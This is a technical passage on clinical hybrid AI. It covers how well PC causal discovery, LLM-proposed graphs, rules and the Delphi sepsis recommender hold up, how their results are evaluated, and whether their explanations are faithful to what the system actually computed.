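A proof of this kind would not detect a reasoning shortcut by itself. For the X-ray system that swaps its two findings, the proof could correctly show that certain pixels guarantee the symbol "collapsed lung" and that this symbol guarantees "urgent". But a radiologist could see from the proof which pixels those are and might recognise that they show fluid.

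## Can data check the causal model and the rules?

A rule that describes a statistical model exactly can still be wrong about patients, as can a causal graph that fits the model's predictions. Patient records can only partly test the rule and the graph. They can often show that a graph is missing an arrow, but they are less reliable for showing which way an arrow points, and they can support a rule that would be dangerous to follow.

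### The PC algorithm

Causal discovery means working out a causal graph from data. A standard method is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. The framework in *Towards Trustworthy Explanations in Clinical AI* (2025) combines the algorithm with prior medical knowledge to choose the inputs for a prediction model, and a system that recommends sepsis treatment uses it to learn causal graphs.

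PC relies on tests of independence. Two variables are independent if knowing one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. They are independent given a third variable if this holds within each group of patients who share the same value of the third. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* describes four steps, which are roughly:

1. Link every pair of variables, without arrows.
2. Remove the link between two variables if they are independent, either outright or given some set of other variables. Remember that set.
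3. Find every trio in which X and Z each have a link to Y but not to each other. If Y was not in the set that made X and Z independent, point both arrows at Y.
4. Add an arrow to any remaining link where the opposite direction would create a loop or a new pattern like the one in step 3. Leave the other links without arrows.

The invented clinic from earlier shows why step 3 works. Conditions A and B can each cause the same symptom, but they occur independently, so 10% of patients have B whether or not they have A. Among patients with the symptom, however, everyone without A has B, compared with 48% of those with A. Under PC's assumptions, two variables that are unrelated overall but related within a group defined by a third variable must both be causes of that third variable. PC therefore removes the link between A and B and points arrows from both to the symptom.

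PC learns much less from the invented hospital's data. Asthma, intensive care and death are all related to one another, and each pair stays related when we hold the third variable fixed. PC therefore keeps all three links, finds no trio to use in step 3, and returns a triangle with no arrows.

### Why several graphs fit the same records

There are six ways to put arrows on that triangle without creating a loop, one for each order of the three variables. All six fit the hospital's records perfectly, because the same probabilities can be multiplied together in any order. With A for asthma, C for intensive care and D for death:

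P(A, C, D) = P(A) × P(C | A) × P(D | A, C) = P(C) × P(A | C) × P(D | A, C)

The last expression describes an absurd hospital where intensive care causes asthma. There, 27% of patients get intensive care, and a third of those develop asthma, compared with 1.4% of everyone else. Its records would be identical to those from the original graph. But if the hospital intervened by stopping intensive care, 13.8% of patients would die according to the original graph and 12.2% according to the absurd one.

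Graphs that imply the same independences are called equivalent. *CauTion* (2026) explains that PC returns a class of equivalent graphs, leaving a link undirected when its direction can't be determined from observational data. Here, we know that asthma comes before admission and death comes last, which rules out all but one of the six graphs. Experiments can help too. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (2026) presents a cautious version of PC that leaves some trios of variables ambiguous, and notes that a single intervention on the middle variable resolves each trio.

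### Which graphs can the records refute?

Data can test what a graph implies by leaving out an arrow. Suppose we remove the arrow from asthma to death, so that asthma affects survival only through intensive care. The graph then implies that asthmatics and other patients have the same risk of death at each level of care. But outside intensive care, the risk is 30% for asthmatics and 12% for other patients. In 10,000 records, about 100 patients would be asthmatics outside intensive care, and 30 of them would have died instead of about 12. Chance would almost never produce such a large gap, so the records refute the graph.

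With all three arrows, the graph implies no independence, so observational data cannot refute it. Adding arrows makes a graph harder to refute with this kind of test but provides no evidence that the graph is correct.

Gill, Steele and colleagues (2023) tested a real graph in this way in *Causal modelling demonstrates metabolic power is largely affected by gait kinematics*. They drew the graph from their knowledge of cerebral palsy to explain why walking takes so much energy for children with the condition, and checked the independences it implied against data from 2,157 children. After they adjusted for other variables, every correlation that should have been zero was smaller than 0.2, which is below the usual cut-off of 0.3. They conclude that the graph is plausible. The test is fairly lenient, since a correlation of 0.15 would pass even though chance would rarely produce one that large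 in so many children. Any other graph that implies the same independences would also have passed.

Sometimes a single strange case is enough to cast doubt on a graph. Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026), in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, use the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. They score a value x by how unusual it is:

S(x) = −log P(a value at least as extreme as x)

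A value scores 2.3 if one patient in 10 has a value at least as extreme, and 9.2 if one in 10,000 does. A cause that scores S(x) will typically produce an effect that scores S(y) or more with a probability of at most e^−(S(y) − S(x)), which is 1 in 1,000 for scores of 2.3 and 9.2. So if a graph gives a slightly unusual potassium level as the only cause of an extremely unusual heart rhythm, the graph is probably wrong, unless something disturbed the rhythm directly. The user therefore has to know where the disturbance started, or at least the maximum number of places where it could have started. The test also isn't valid for patients selected because their results looked odd, which is how doctors would usually come across such patients.

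### What can go wrong with PC

PC assumes that the graph has no loops and that the records include every common cause of the variables. A related algorithm, FCI, allows for hidden common causes and marks the arrow ends it can't determine. Both also assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only because of the graph's structure, not because effects happen to cancel out.

Such a cancellation could easily happen in the invented hospital. If 78.4% of asthmatics got intensive care instead of 90%, their overall risk of death would be 10.4%, the same as everyone else's. PC would remove the link between asthma and death in step 2. In step 3, it would point both remaining arrows at intensive care, so its graph would show death as a cause of admission to intensive care.

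Near-cancellation has the same effect when there are few records. With the original figures and 1,000 patients, about 7 or 8 of the 100 asthmatics die, and 94 of the other 900. A standard test would usually miss that difference, so PC would usually draw the same absurd arrow. With 10,000 patients, PC would usually keep the link. *AnchorFCI* warns that falsely detected independences can produce conflicting arrows, and that this gets worse in graphs with ten or more variables because they require more tests.

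More data doesn't remove every error from a learned causal graph. *CasualSynth* (2026) reports PC's errors on ALARM, a patient-monitoring network whose correct graph is known. PC made 12 errors with 1,000 cases and still made 9 with 10,000, in the same two parts of the network.

One way to find unstable arrows is to draw many random samples from the records and learn a graph from each. *Cognitive and affective networks in patients referred for cognitive screening* did this for a graph with seven arrows between cognitive and emotional measures. Only one arrow had a fairly certain direction, which was the same in 80% of the samples. For three others, the figure was between 52% and 58%, barely better than chance. A doctor who saw only the final graph could not tell which directions were uncertain.

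### Tests against experts' graphs

In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Causal Discovery in Cerebral Palsy*, Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared graphs learned by PC with two expert-designed graphs, one of them by Gill and colleagues. They counted how many arrows someone would have to add, delete or reverse to turn each learned graph into the expert one. The recall figures imply that the expert graphs have 30 and 16 arrows. The researchers also had a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judge every pair of variables from written descriptions, with and without RAPTOR, a program that retrieves summaries of relevant research.

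| Method | Energy use: correct arrows | Energy use: errors | Walking pattern: correct arrows | Walking pattern: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 4 of 30 | 32 | 3 of 16 | 13 |
| Language model | 17 of 30 | 28 | 15 of 16 | 12 |
| Language model with RAPTOR | 29 of 30 | 12 | 13 of 16 | 15 |
| No arrows at all | 0 of 30 | 30 | 0 of 16 | 16 |

On energy use, PC did worse than a graph with no arrows would have. On walking patterns, going by the figures, it drew nine arrows, all between variables that the experts had also linked, but pointed six of them the wrong way. Hidden causes may be part of the reason. Gill and colleagues' graph includes the child's original brain injury, which nobody measured and affects several of the impairments.

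The results were no better for gestational diabetes, which begins in pregnancy. Zahoor, Constantinou and colleagues (2025), in *Causal insights into gestational diabetes mellitus*, ran 20 discovery algorithms on the records of 1,808 patients in Cork, Ireland. GPT-4 drafted the reference graph, the researchers checked it against the literature, and two clinicians reviewed it. The best algorithms had an F1 of 0.16, and a variant of PC had 0.02. LiNGAM made the fewest errors, mainly because it drew so few arrows, and it found none of the arrows in the reference graph. The data were difficult, with more than 70% of the values missing for some variables. The researchers also had to pick a graph at random when an algorithm returned a class of equivalent graphs.

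These comparisons measure agreement with experts, who can also be wrong. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* (Deng and Du, 2026) reviewed 72 causal graphs from studies in four leading journals. The studies didn't say whether there was any evidence for the arrows in 50 of these graphs, and they cited published evidence for only 11.

### Graphs from language models

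The language model's results look much better than PC's, but they are a different kind of evidence because the model used no patient data. It drew on medical literature, as the experts had, so it could repeat their mistakes. Batool and colleagues excluded the two papers with the expert graphs from the retrieved research, but the model's training data may have included them.

Memorization is a known problem in such tests. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) asked GPT-5-nano for the structure of Asia, a small and widely published network about lung disease, and the model reproduced the graph almost perfectly. It showed little or no memorization of the other networks tested. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) avoids the problem by testing models on newly composed graphs.

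Language models also tend to draw too many arrows. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) used six published graphs to ask 12 models whether one variable directly causes another. The models answered yes for 40% of pairs with only an indirect effect and 36% of pairs where the arrow runs the other way, compared with 28% of the other pairs without an arrow. In more than 80% of the mistakes about indirect and reversed effects, they reported at least 80% confidence. On a liver disease network, fewer than one in ten of the arrows they proposed were in the published graph. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do better.

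Agreement between different models' answers, or between answers to differently worded questions, seemed to be a better guide than a model's stated confidence, although the difference was not statistically significant. Kumar and colleagues recommend treating the answers as suggestions that need outside checking. PC-Guess, from *From Guess2Graph* (2025), is one way to do that. An expert's guesses affect the order in which PC runs its tests, but the tests still decide which links to remove.

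### A bad rule that the records support

The rule "IF asthma THEN lower risk" would pass an ordinary statistical test. In 10,000 records from the invented hospital, 75 of the 1,000 asthmatics die, compared with the 104 we would expect at the other patients' death rate. New records would keep confirming the rule as long as the hospital kept sending asthmatics to intensive care. Evidence against it would appear only after the hospital started using the rule to send asthmatics home.

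The rule that a doctor must review every asthmatic before home treatment is a good one, but the same comparison makes it look pointless because asthmatics appear to be at lower risk. To test the rule, we need to know the risk asthmatics would face without intensive care, and we can use the causal model to choose which patients to compare. Of the 100 asthmatics outside intensive care, 30 die (95% confidence interval about 21% to 39%). Even the low end is well above the 12% for other patients. If those 100 are the mildest cases, as they probably would be in a real hospital, the argument for the rule is even stronger.

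### When the parts disagree

A hybrid system can also compare its parts with one another for each patient. Suppose an asthmatic in the invented hospital is not in intensive care, which has only a 10% chance under the causal model. Somebody may have recorded the asthma by mistake, the admission policy may have changed, the graph may lack a relevant cause such as a shortage of beds, or the patient may be unusual.

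Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, measure how badly a patient's findings fit together:

conf(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x) × P(y) / P(x and y) ]

The result is positive when the findings occur together less often than they would if they were unrelated. For this patient, it is log₂(0.10 × 0.73 / 0.01) = 2.9. *Conflict and Surprise* (Laskey, 2013), a paper from 1991, shows that small positive values can be common even when the model is right, but very large ones are highly improbable. If the model is right, the chance of a value of k or more is at most 2^−k, so 2.9 is only a mild warning.

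Jensen and colleagues tried the measure on part of MUNIN, a system for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders. They entered a set of supposedly normal findings and got a conflict of 23.3, which a correct model would produce at most once in about 10 million cases. The program traced much of the conflict to one part of the network, and the expert who had supplied the findings realised he had given one value as 200 microvolts instead of 540. With the correct value, the conflict fell to −1.5.

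The measure can't distinguish a typing error from a patient whom the model doesn't cover, such as a man whose blood sample ends up in a program for monitoring pregnancies. But it can help identify a rare situation that the model does include. A hypothesis H explains the conflict away if log₂[P(H | findings) / P(H)] is larger than the conflict. Suppose the intensive care unit is full 2% of the time and can't admit anyone then. For an asthmatic outside intensive care, the probability that the unit is full rises to 20%. A full unit would explain the conflict, since log₂(20/2) = 3.3, which is larger than the conflict of 2.9. At 20%, a full unit is still only a possibility, but a phone call could establish whether it is full.

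Other explanations require looking at many patients:

| Possible reason | Pattern in the records | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Data fault | One value conflicts with the rest, or many values shift on the same day | Repeat the measurement and look for changes in equipment or software |
| Outdated or broken rule | The rule suddenly applies much more or less often | Compare it with current guidelines and check the codes it uses |
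| Missing cause | The same conflict recurs in patients who have something else in common | Add that factor to the graph and test it again |
| Unusual patient | The conflict is isolated, and a rare condition may explain it | Examine the patient for that condition |

Rules often fail for technical reasons. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found causes such as changed codes, software upgrades and accidental edits. The failures often lasted a long time, and alerts that had stopped appearing were especially hard to notice. Counting how often each rule applies can help detect these failures. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, examined five years of counts for 226 rules and found 21 suspicious changes. A sudden change shows when something happened,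 but someone still has to find out whether the rule, the data or the patients changed.

A causal model can narrow this down, because each of its equations can be checked separately. Suppose the death rate among the invented hospital's asthmatics doubles from 7.5% to 15%. With a statistical model whose only input is asthma, the hospital could see that the predictions had become too low, but not why. In the records, the share of asthmatics treated outside intensive care has risen from 10% to 40%, while their risk of death is still 5% in intensive care and 30% outside it. Only the equation for care has changed, so the hospital should look for a new admission policy or a shortage of beds before looking for a more dangerous form of pneumonia.

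## How does a system with all three parts reach and explain a recommendation?

Engineers may be able to check each part of a hybrid system separately, but the system must still combine the parts' outputs into one recommendation. An explanation of that recommendation is accurate only if it reflects how the system combined them.

The parts can run in sequence, each working on the output of the one before. Rules can limit what a neural network learns during training. Or a network and a set of rules can each score the options, and a further step then weighs the scores. Delphi, which recommends treatments for sepsis, weighs scores this way. It also contains causal graphs, so it has some version of all three kinds of model. Eight doctors have tried it out.

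### Sequences and limits

Das and Tan propose a sequence for predicting risk from medical images and records. A neural network condenses the data into a list of numbers, Z. A second step translates Z into medical concepts, S, such as how advanced a disease is. A reasoning program then picks the decision y that is most probable given S and a body of clinical knowledge, K:

S = η(Z), then Ŷ = the y with the highest P(y | S, K)

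Developers can use the causal model to work out what Z should leave out. For example, among patients with the same disease, Z should not depend on the scanner. A network that did not use the image at all would also pass this test, so developers also have to check that Z still contains information about the disease.

Das and Tan use a simplified breast cancer screening guideline as an example of a rule. Under this rule, a woman aged 45 to 54 should have a mammogram every year if her lifetime risk is above 20% and she has either a family history or a BRCA mutation. The network estimates the risk, and the other facts come from her records. For a 48-year-old woman with a 24% risk and a family history, the explanation consists of those three facts. It is accurate but gives no reason for the 24% estimate, and the rule would not have applied if the estimate had been 19%.

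People can update a written rule without retraining the network, and they can also find gaps in it. Das and Tan's other rule recommends a mammogram every two years from the age of 55 if the risk is at most 15%, so a woman of 60 with a risk of 25% gets no recommendation at all. The framework is a guide to design, and Das and Tan did not build or test a system.

In *Toward Interpretable Hybrid AI*, Chudasama, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a sequence of programs for lung cancer. The first combines rules with machine learning to predict missing links in a knowledge graph, a database of connected medical facts. The second uses the result to predict how a patient would do under a different treatment, so a false link from the first program could distort that prediction.

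*A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) rates sequences highly for tracing and correcting mistakes, because a reviewer can tell whether the network misread the image or the rule was wrong. It rates sequences low for verification, because nobody can guarantee what the network will recognise. Systems that use rules only as a penalty during training get a low rating for correction, because changing a rule means retraining the network.

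Limits on training are nevertheless common. *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (van Bekkum, de Boer and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of more than 100 systems in which prior knowledge guides the training. *Graph–Neurosymbolic Neural Networks for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support* (Akande, Misra and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses rules as limits at every stage. The system represents patients and medical entities as a graph, and logical rules restrict how it builds the graph, how information passes along the links and what the network may conclude.

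On two collections of patient records, MIMIC-IV and eICU, Akande and colleagues report competitive predictions, substantially fewer violations of clinical rules, and explanations that agree with the rules. A system built this way should achieve the last two results even if some of the rules are wrong for a particular patient.

### From measurements to a graph

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors support the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which are drugs that narrow the blood vessels. In *Delphi*, Tao, Qin and colleagues (2026) built a system that recommends doses of both. They prepared their data the same way as an earlier system, the AI Clinician, which divides a patient's stay into four-hour steps and each treatment into five dose levels, giving 25 possible dose combinations at every step.

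Delphi's statistical model is a deep Q-network, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. For each treatment, it estimates a Q-value, the total reward expected from giving that treatment now and choosing later treatments well. In sepsis research, the reward usually depends on whether the patient survives and sometimes, to a lesser extent, on changes in organ function.

Tao and colleagues use causal graphs to explain why a treatment suits the patient, rules to explain why it is safe, and a language model to explain why the system chose it. Their example patient has a very low mean arterial pressure (55 mmHg) and a moderately high lactate (3.8 mmol/L).

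Delphi first replaces each measurement with a category such as "low" or "normal", using thresholds from guidelines, and groups the measurements by organ system. It then assigns the patient to one of six subgroups according to what is failing: the brain, the lungs, blood clotting, the liver, the circulation or the kidneys. Tao and colleagues had already used the PC algorithm to learn a causal graph for each subgroup, using data only from patients with that kind of failure. The example patient would presumably get the circulation graph.

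Next, Delphi adapts the graph to the patient:

strength of the link from i to j = E(i, j) × α(i, j)

E is 1 if the subgroup's graph contains the link and 0 if it doesn't. The factor α lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the patient's current state. All links between the same two organ systems share one α, which saves computation. Delphi then averages the result with the graph from the previous time step, so the graph changes gradually.

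Tao and colleagues call these graphs personalised, but the adaptation is fairly limited. The factor can weaken a link from the subgroup's graph but can't add one. It also can't weaken just one of the links from the circulation to the kidneys. A patient whose lungs and kidneys are both failing still belongs to only one subgroup at a time.

A graph neural network then turns the graph into a description of the patient. It starts with a list of numbers for each variable and updates the lists in several rounds:

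new list for i = σ(W₁ × list for i + W₂ × sum of the lists for i's causes + b) + γ × original list for i

Training determines W₁, W₂ and b, and σ is a simple non-linear function. The last term, weighted by γ, keeps some of the original measurement. Information moves one link further in each round. After three rounds, the list for creatinine, a marker of kidney function, can reflect a low blood volume, which lowers blood pressure and so reduces blood flow to the kidneys.

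As printed, the formula includes a cause only if the link has a strength of exactly 1, but the function that produces α never quite reaches 1, so no information would pass along the graph. The software presumably does something else, such as multiplying each list by the strength of its link, but it is unclear how the personalised strengths affect the treatment.

These graphs are also not full causal models. The arrows only determine which lists the network adds together, and all the arrows in a round share the same W₂, so the variables don't have separate mechanisms. Tao and colleagues do not describe using the graphs to calculate interventions or counterfactuals. Such a graph can show that blood pressure contributed to the description of the kidneys, but not how much the creatinine would fall if a drug raised the pressure.

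### Scoring the rules

Some of Delphi's rules come from guidelines that physicians supplied, and others from a Q-network that Tao and colleagues had trained beforehand. They looked for patterns in the treatments the network favoured and discarded any that appeared in less than 3% of the data. To decide which measurements to put in a rule, they calculated how much the Q-value changes when each measurement changes slightly.

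The 3% limit removes accidental patterns, but it can also remove rules about rare dangers. In the invented hospital, asthmatics outside intensive care are only 1% of patients, so this procedure would drop any rule about them.

One rule applies to the example patient: IF mean arterial pressure is low AND lactate is high THEN recommend a medium dose of vasopressor. Delphi uses the function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) to calculate how well the patient meets each condition. The result is 0.5 at the threshold and approaches 1 as the measurement gets worse:

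- Pressure is low: σ((65 − 55) / 5) = σ(2) = 0.88
- Lactate is high: σ((3.8 − 2.5) / 2) = σ(0.65) = 0.66

It then multiplies these scores by each other and by the rule's learned weight, which is 0.8 here:

support = 0.8 × 0.88 × 0.66 = 0.46

Tao and colleagues round the two conditions to 0.9 and 0.7 before multiplying, so they get 0.504. Rounding is fine for an illustration, but the result is about 9% too high, enough to change a close decision.

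The rule's support never falls to zero. For a patient with a pressure of 75 and a lactate of 1, it is still 0.03. Multiplying the scores also tends to give less support to rules with more conditions. Before weighting, a rule with four conditions that each score 0.9 gets 0.66, while a rule with one such condition gets 0.9.

The support is a score rather than a limit, although Tao and colleagues call the rules guardrails. Training sets the weights for guideline rules as well as for rules from the network, so it could reduce the influence of a guideline that fits the records badly, whereas the invented hospital's written rule about asthma can't be outweighed.

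### The weighted choice

Delphi combines the Q-values with the rule support and adjusts the balance according to its confidence in each. A simplified version, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, would be:

total = g × network's score + (1 − g) × rule support

Suppose the network gives 0.70 to a low dose of vasopressor and 0.60 to a medium dose, while the rules give them 0.10 and 0.46.

| Weight on the network (g) | Total for the low dose | Total for the medium dose | Recommendation |
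|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.57 | Low |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.53 | Medium |

Both rows have the same patient, network and rules, and differ only in the balance. (In the first row, the rounded support of 0.504 would have been just enough to change the choice to the medium dose.) To understand the recommendation, a doctor would need to know g as well as the scores.

Once Delphi has chosen a treatment, the language model DeepSeek-V3 writes the explanation. It receives the patient's measurements, subgroup and adapted graph, the Q-values, the active rules with their weights, and the guideline rules that support the recommendation. It does not receive the balance between the network and the rules. If Delphi recommends the medium dose, the explanation could cite the rule about pressure and lactate without mentioning that the network scored the low dose higher. The active rules might include a guideline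 against the treatment, but only the guidelines in favour are also listed separately.

The language model writes last, so its text can't affect the treatment. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) chose the same order for this reason in their sepsis system, described in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*.

### Estimating results from old records

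Tao and colleagues trained Delphi on 16,753 patient trajectories from MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive care records, and tested it on another 4,189. Doctors had treated all these patients without Delphi's advice, so the researchers had to use the outcomes of the doctors' decisions to estimate how well that advice would have worked.

One method, weighted importance sampling (WIS), gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what Delphi would have done. For each patient, it multiplies together one ratio per time step:

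weight = product of [Delphi's probability of the recorded treatment / doctors' probability of it]

The estimate is the weighted average of the patients' rewards. The weights can become extreme. If Delphi is 1.5 times as likely as the doctors to choose each recorded treatment, a patient with 18 time steps gets a weight of about 1,500. The doubly robust (DR) estimate also uses a model that predicts the rewards, and is reliable if either the weights or the model is right.

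The table compares Delphi with three earlier systems. WD3QNE incorporates human expertise, and DeD is designed to avoid high-risk treatments. The numbers in brackets show how many patient clusters each system used. Higher values are better except for the two errors, which measure how far the recommended doses are from those doctors gave.

| System | WIS | WIS averaged over 100 resamples | DR | Fluid error | Vasopressor error | Agreement with doctors per time step (F1) |
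|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 1.47 | 0.78 | 1.29 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| AI Clinician (100) | 0.91 | 0.87 | −0.04 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| AI Clinician (750) | 0.94 | −0.35 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| WD3QNE (750) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| DeD (750) | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

Delphi has the highest plain WIS and DR in the table. But averaging over random resamples of the patients cuts its WIS almost in half, to slightly below the figures for three of the other four. Resampling shouldn't change a stable estimate much, so a few heavily weighted patients probably account for much of the plain WIS of 1.47.

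The effective sample size measures this problem:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and another has a weight of 99, the effective sample size is about 4 instead of 100. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of only 93.6. Delphi's estimates would be much easier to judge if they came with an effective sample size.

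Tao and colleagues also tried DeD with six groups of patients, like Delphi's subgroups. DeD's DR rose to 3.02, more than twice Delphi's. They conclude that avoiding the worst outcomes is an effective strategy, which may be true. The result also means that either Delphi isn't the best system on this measure or the measure isn't very reliable.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) give other grounds for doubting such measures. In *Position*, they ran more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis data and found that the results varied considerably with the choice of measure and reward. Random treatment sometimes did better than reinforcement learning. They recommend including random treatment as a baseline. Tao and colleagues took their measures from this paper, but Delphi's comparison has no such baseline.

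Agreement with doctors doesn't prove that a treatment is good either. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) criticizes standard measures such as mean squared error for assessing only how well a system imitates what doctors did.

### Removing one part at a time

To find out what each part contributes, Tao and colleagues removed them one by one.

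| Version | WIS | DR | Fluid error | Vasopressor error | Agreement per patient (F1) | Agreement per time step (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| No causal graph | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| No rules | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| No graph network | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.65 |

The estimated value of the treatments fell each time a part was removed, which is evidence that the parts are useful. However, removing the causal graph brought the recommended fluids much closer to what doctors gave, reducing the error from 0.79 to 0.47, and improved agreement per patient. Removing the graph network improved agreement per time step but reduced it per patient. These large, opposing differences might partly reflect chance in training, and repeating the training several times would show how much.

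The comparison also can't show whether the graph helps because it is causal. To test this, Tao and colleagues could have replaced it with a graph of correlations that has the same number of links. If Delphi did equally well, the benefit would come from having some structure and not from getting the causes right. The test of the rules shows that they raise the estimated reward, but Tao and colleagues introduced them for safety, and none of the measures counts unsafe doses or broken guidelines.

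### Are Delphi's graphs causal?

Each graph comes from patients selected because a particular organ system was failing, and selection can create links that don't exist among patients in general. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary trial for Alzheimer's patients. Blood glucose and hearing are unrelated in the population, but both contribute to the disease in the example, so they become related among the patients in the trial. If doctors gave some of these patients a drug to lower their glucose and applied standard discovery methods to the results, they would wrongly conclude that hearing affects blood glucose.

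Delphi's neurological subgroup contains patients with impaired consciousness, which low oxygen and low blood sugar can both cause. The two could therefore become related within this subgroup, like the invented clinic's two conditions among patients with the symptom. PC could then link oxygen to blood sugar.

Hidden causes are another problem. A severe infection affects many measurements at once, and the records may not fully capture how severe it is. PC can then leave false links between the measurements, as *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) explains.

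Treatment can hide real effects too. Doctors give vasopressors to patients with low blood pressure, so some of the sickest patients have normal pressure in the records. A graph learned from those records may understate how much low pressure harms the kidneys, much as treatment hid the danger of asthma in the Pittsburgh records.

The possibility of false links weakens Delphi's explanations. A doctor who reads that low blood pressure is damaging the kidneys will take it as a claim about the patient's body, and the graph alone is not enough evidence for that. False links don't necessarily lead Delphi to choose bad treatments, because they can still be useful for prediction.

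### One reason or two?

Delphi's explanation may cite both a high Q-value and a rule in favour of the same treatment. If the rule comes from a guideline, it may well give the doctor a second reason to accept the treatment, because guidelines draw on evidence from outside these records. But a rule distilled from a Q-network mostly repeats in words what the network learned from the same patients. If the network has learned a mistake like the one about asthma, the rule will seem to confirm it.

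The weights on the rules have a similar weakness. In Tao and colleagues' example, a weight of 0.8 means that the rule appears frequently in successful treatments. Suppose 900 mildly ill patients get a low dose of a drug and 95% survive, while 100 severely ill patients get a high dose and 60% survive. Of the 915 survivors, 855 (93%) had the low dose. The share would still be 93% if the low dose would have killed every severely ill patient.

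In *From Black Box to Bedside*, Lan, Yu and Charles also distil a Q-network for sepsis, but into small decision trees, and call this post hoc interpretability. In Delphi, the distilled rules help choose the treatment, so an explanation that cites one can be faithful, though it still isn't independent evidence that the treatment is right.

Delphi also obtains its causal graphs and its rules by separate procedures and doesn't check one against the other, whereas Swartout's XPLAIN derived its rules from causal links. If Delphi's language model describes a causal chain and then cites a rule, a reader may assume that the chain justifies the rule. Labeling each rule "from a guideline" or "learned from the network" would at least let the doctor see where it came from.

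### What eight doctors thought

Eight intensive care physicians rated treatment decisions for 50 real sepsis patients on a scale from 1 to 7, without being told whether each decision came from Delphi or from the doctors who had treated the patient.

| Measure | Delphi | Treating doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 5.40 | 4.96 |
| Trust | 5.20 | 4.78 |
| Safety | 5.01 | 4.54 |
| Would adopt the treatment | 83.75% | 78.00% |
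| Time spent reviewing | 12.1 seconds | 4.18 seconds |

Tao and colleagues report a 10.4% improvement in safety, which is less than half a point on the scale. The adoption rates would fit 335 and 312 out of 400 judgements, the number that eight doctors would make if each judged 50 patients once. If those judgements were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. They aren't independent, because each doctor made many of them, so the evidence is weaker than that. The sample is also somewhat unclear, because the chart of the results covers only 10 treatments.

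The study can't show how much of the difference is due to the explanations. Delphi often recommended different treatments from those the doctors had given, and the raters may simply have preferred Delphi's treatments. Reviewing may have taken longer only because Delphi's recommendations came with more text to read, though Tao and colleagues interpret the extra time as a sign of reflection. The extra text could also have revealed which decisions were Delphi's.

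A smaller comparison of 30 items comes closer to testing the explanations. The physicians rated Delphi with its explanations against the AI Clinician without any, for the same patients. Delphi scored higher for understandability (4.8 against 4.5), trust (4.6 against 4.3), effectiveness (4.5 against 4.2), satisfaction (4.2 against 4.0) and safety (4.0 against 3.8). But the two systems can recommend different treatments, which could affect the ratings. If the explanations were the main reason for the higher ratings, we would expect understandability to improve more than effectiveness, but both improved by 0.3.

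To isolate the effect of the explanations, Tao and colleagues could have shown two groups of doctors the same recommendations and given only one group the explanations. Some of the recommendations would have to be wrong, because explanations could also raise the adoption rate by making doctors more willing to accept every recommended treatment.

The researchers also asked the physicians why they had rejected some of Delphi's treatments. The reasons were that Delphi had left out key factors (30%), that the plan was too simple and conflicted with their clinical judgement (25%), that the explanation wasn't clear enough (20%), that they preferred another option from their own experience (15%) and that the treatment seemed unsafe (10%). The explanations may have helped physicians make some of these rejections, because a doctor who can see which factors a system used can more easily notice that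 one is missing.

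## When is the explanation justified, and when is it post hoc?

An explanation can reveal a missing factor only if it lists the factors the system used. It might instead list sound medical reasons that had no effect on the recommendation. It might also describe exactly what the system did, even though that makes no medical sense. Judging an explanation therefore requires checking both whether the stated reasons reflect what produced the output and whether they support the conclusion.

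### Four combinations

XPLAIN's explanation for lowering the digitalis dose of a patient with high calcium cites the causal links from which the program derived its rule, and those links are a good reason for caution. The Pittsburgh rule learner also used its rule "IF asthma THEN lower risk", but that rule is no reason to treat someone with asthma at home.

A sound reason can also have nothing to do with how the software reached its output. In one of the hybrid designs that van Bekkum and colleagues catalogue, a neural network labels an input, such as an image. A separate reasoning program then takes the input and the label and searches its background knowledge for a reason that would justify the label. Van Bekkum and colleagues call the result a "rational reconstruction" and emphasise that it need not reflect the statistical computation. They cite one system that uses formal logic to justify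 a deep network's classifications, and another that uses knowledge graphs to account for patterns in Google search data. Wick and Thompson's reconstructive explanation had the same structure, with an expert system in place of the network.

Some explanations fail on both counts. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, describe a system that predicts deaths among heart failure patients and uses a language model to write the explanations. In some runs, a small language model wrote that the patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two drugs that strengthen the heartbeat, when the patient was receiving neither.

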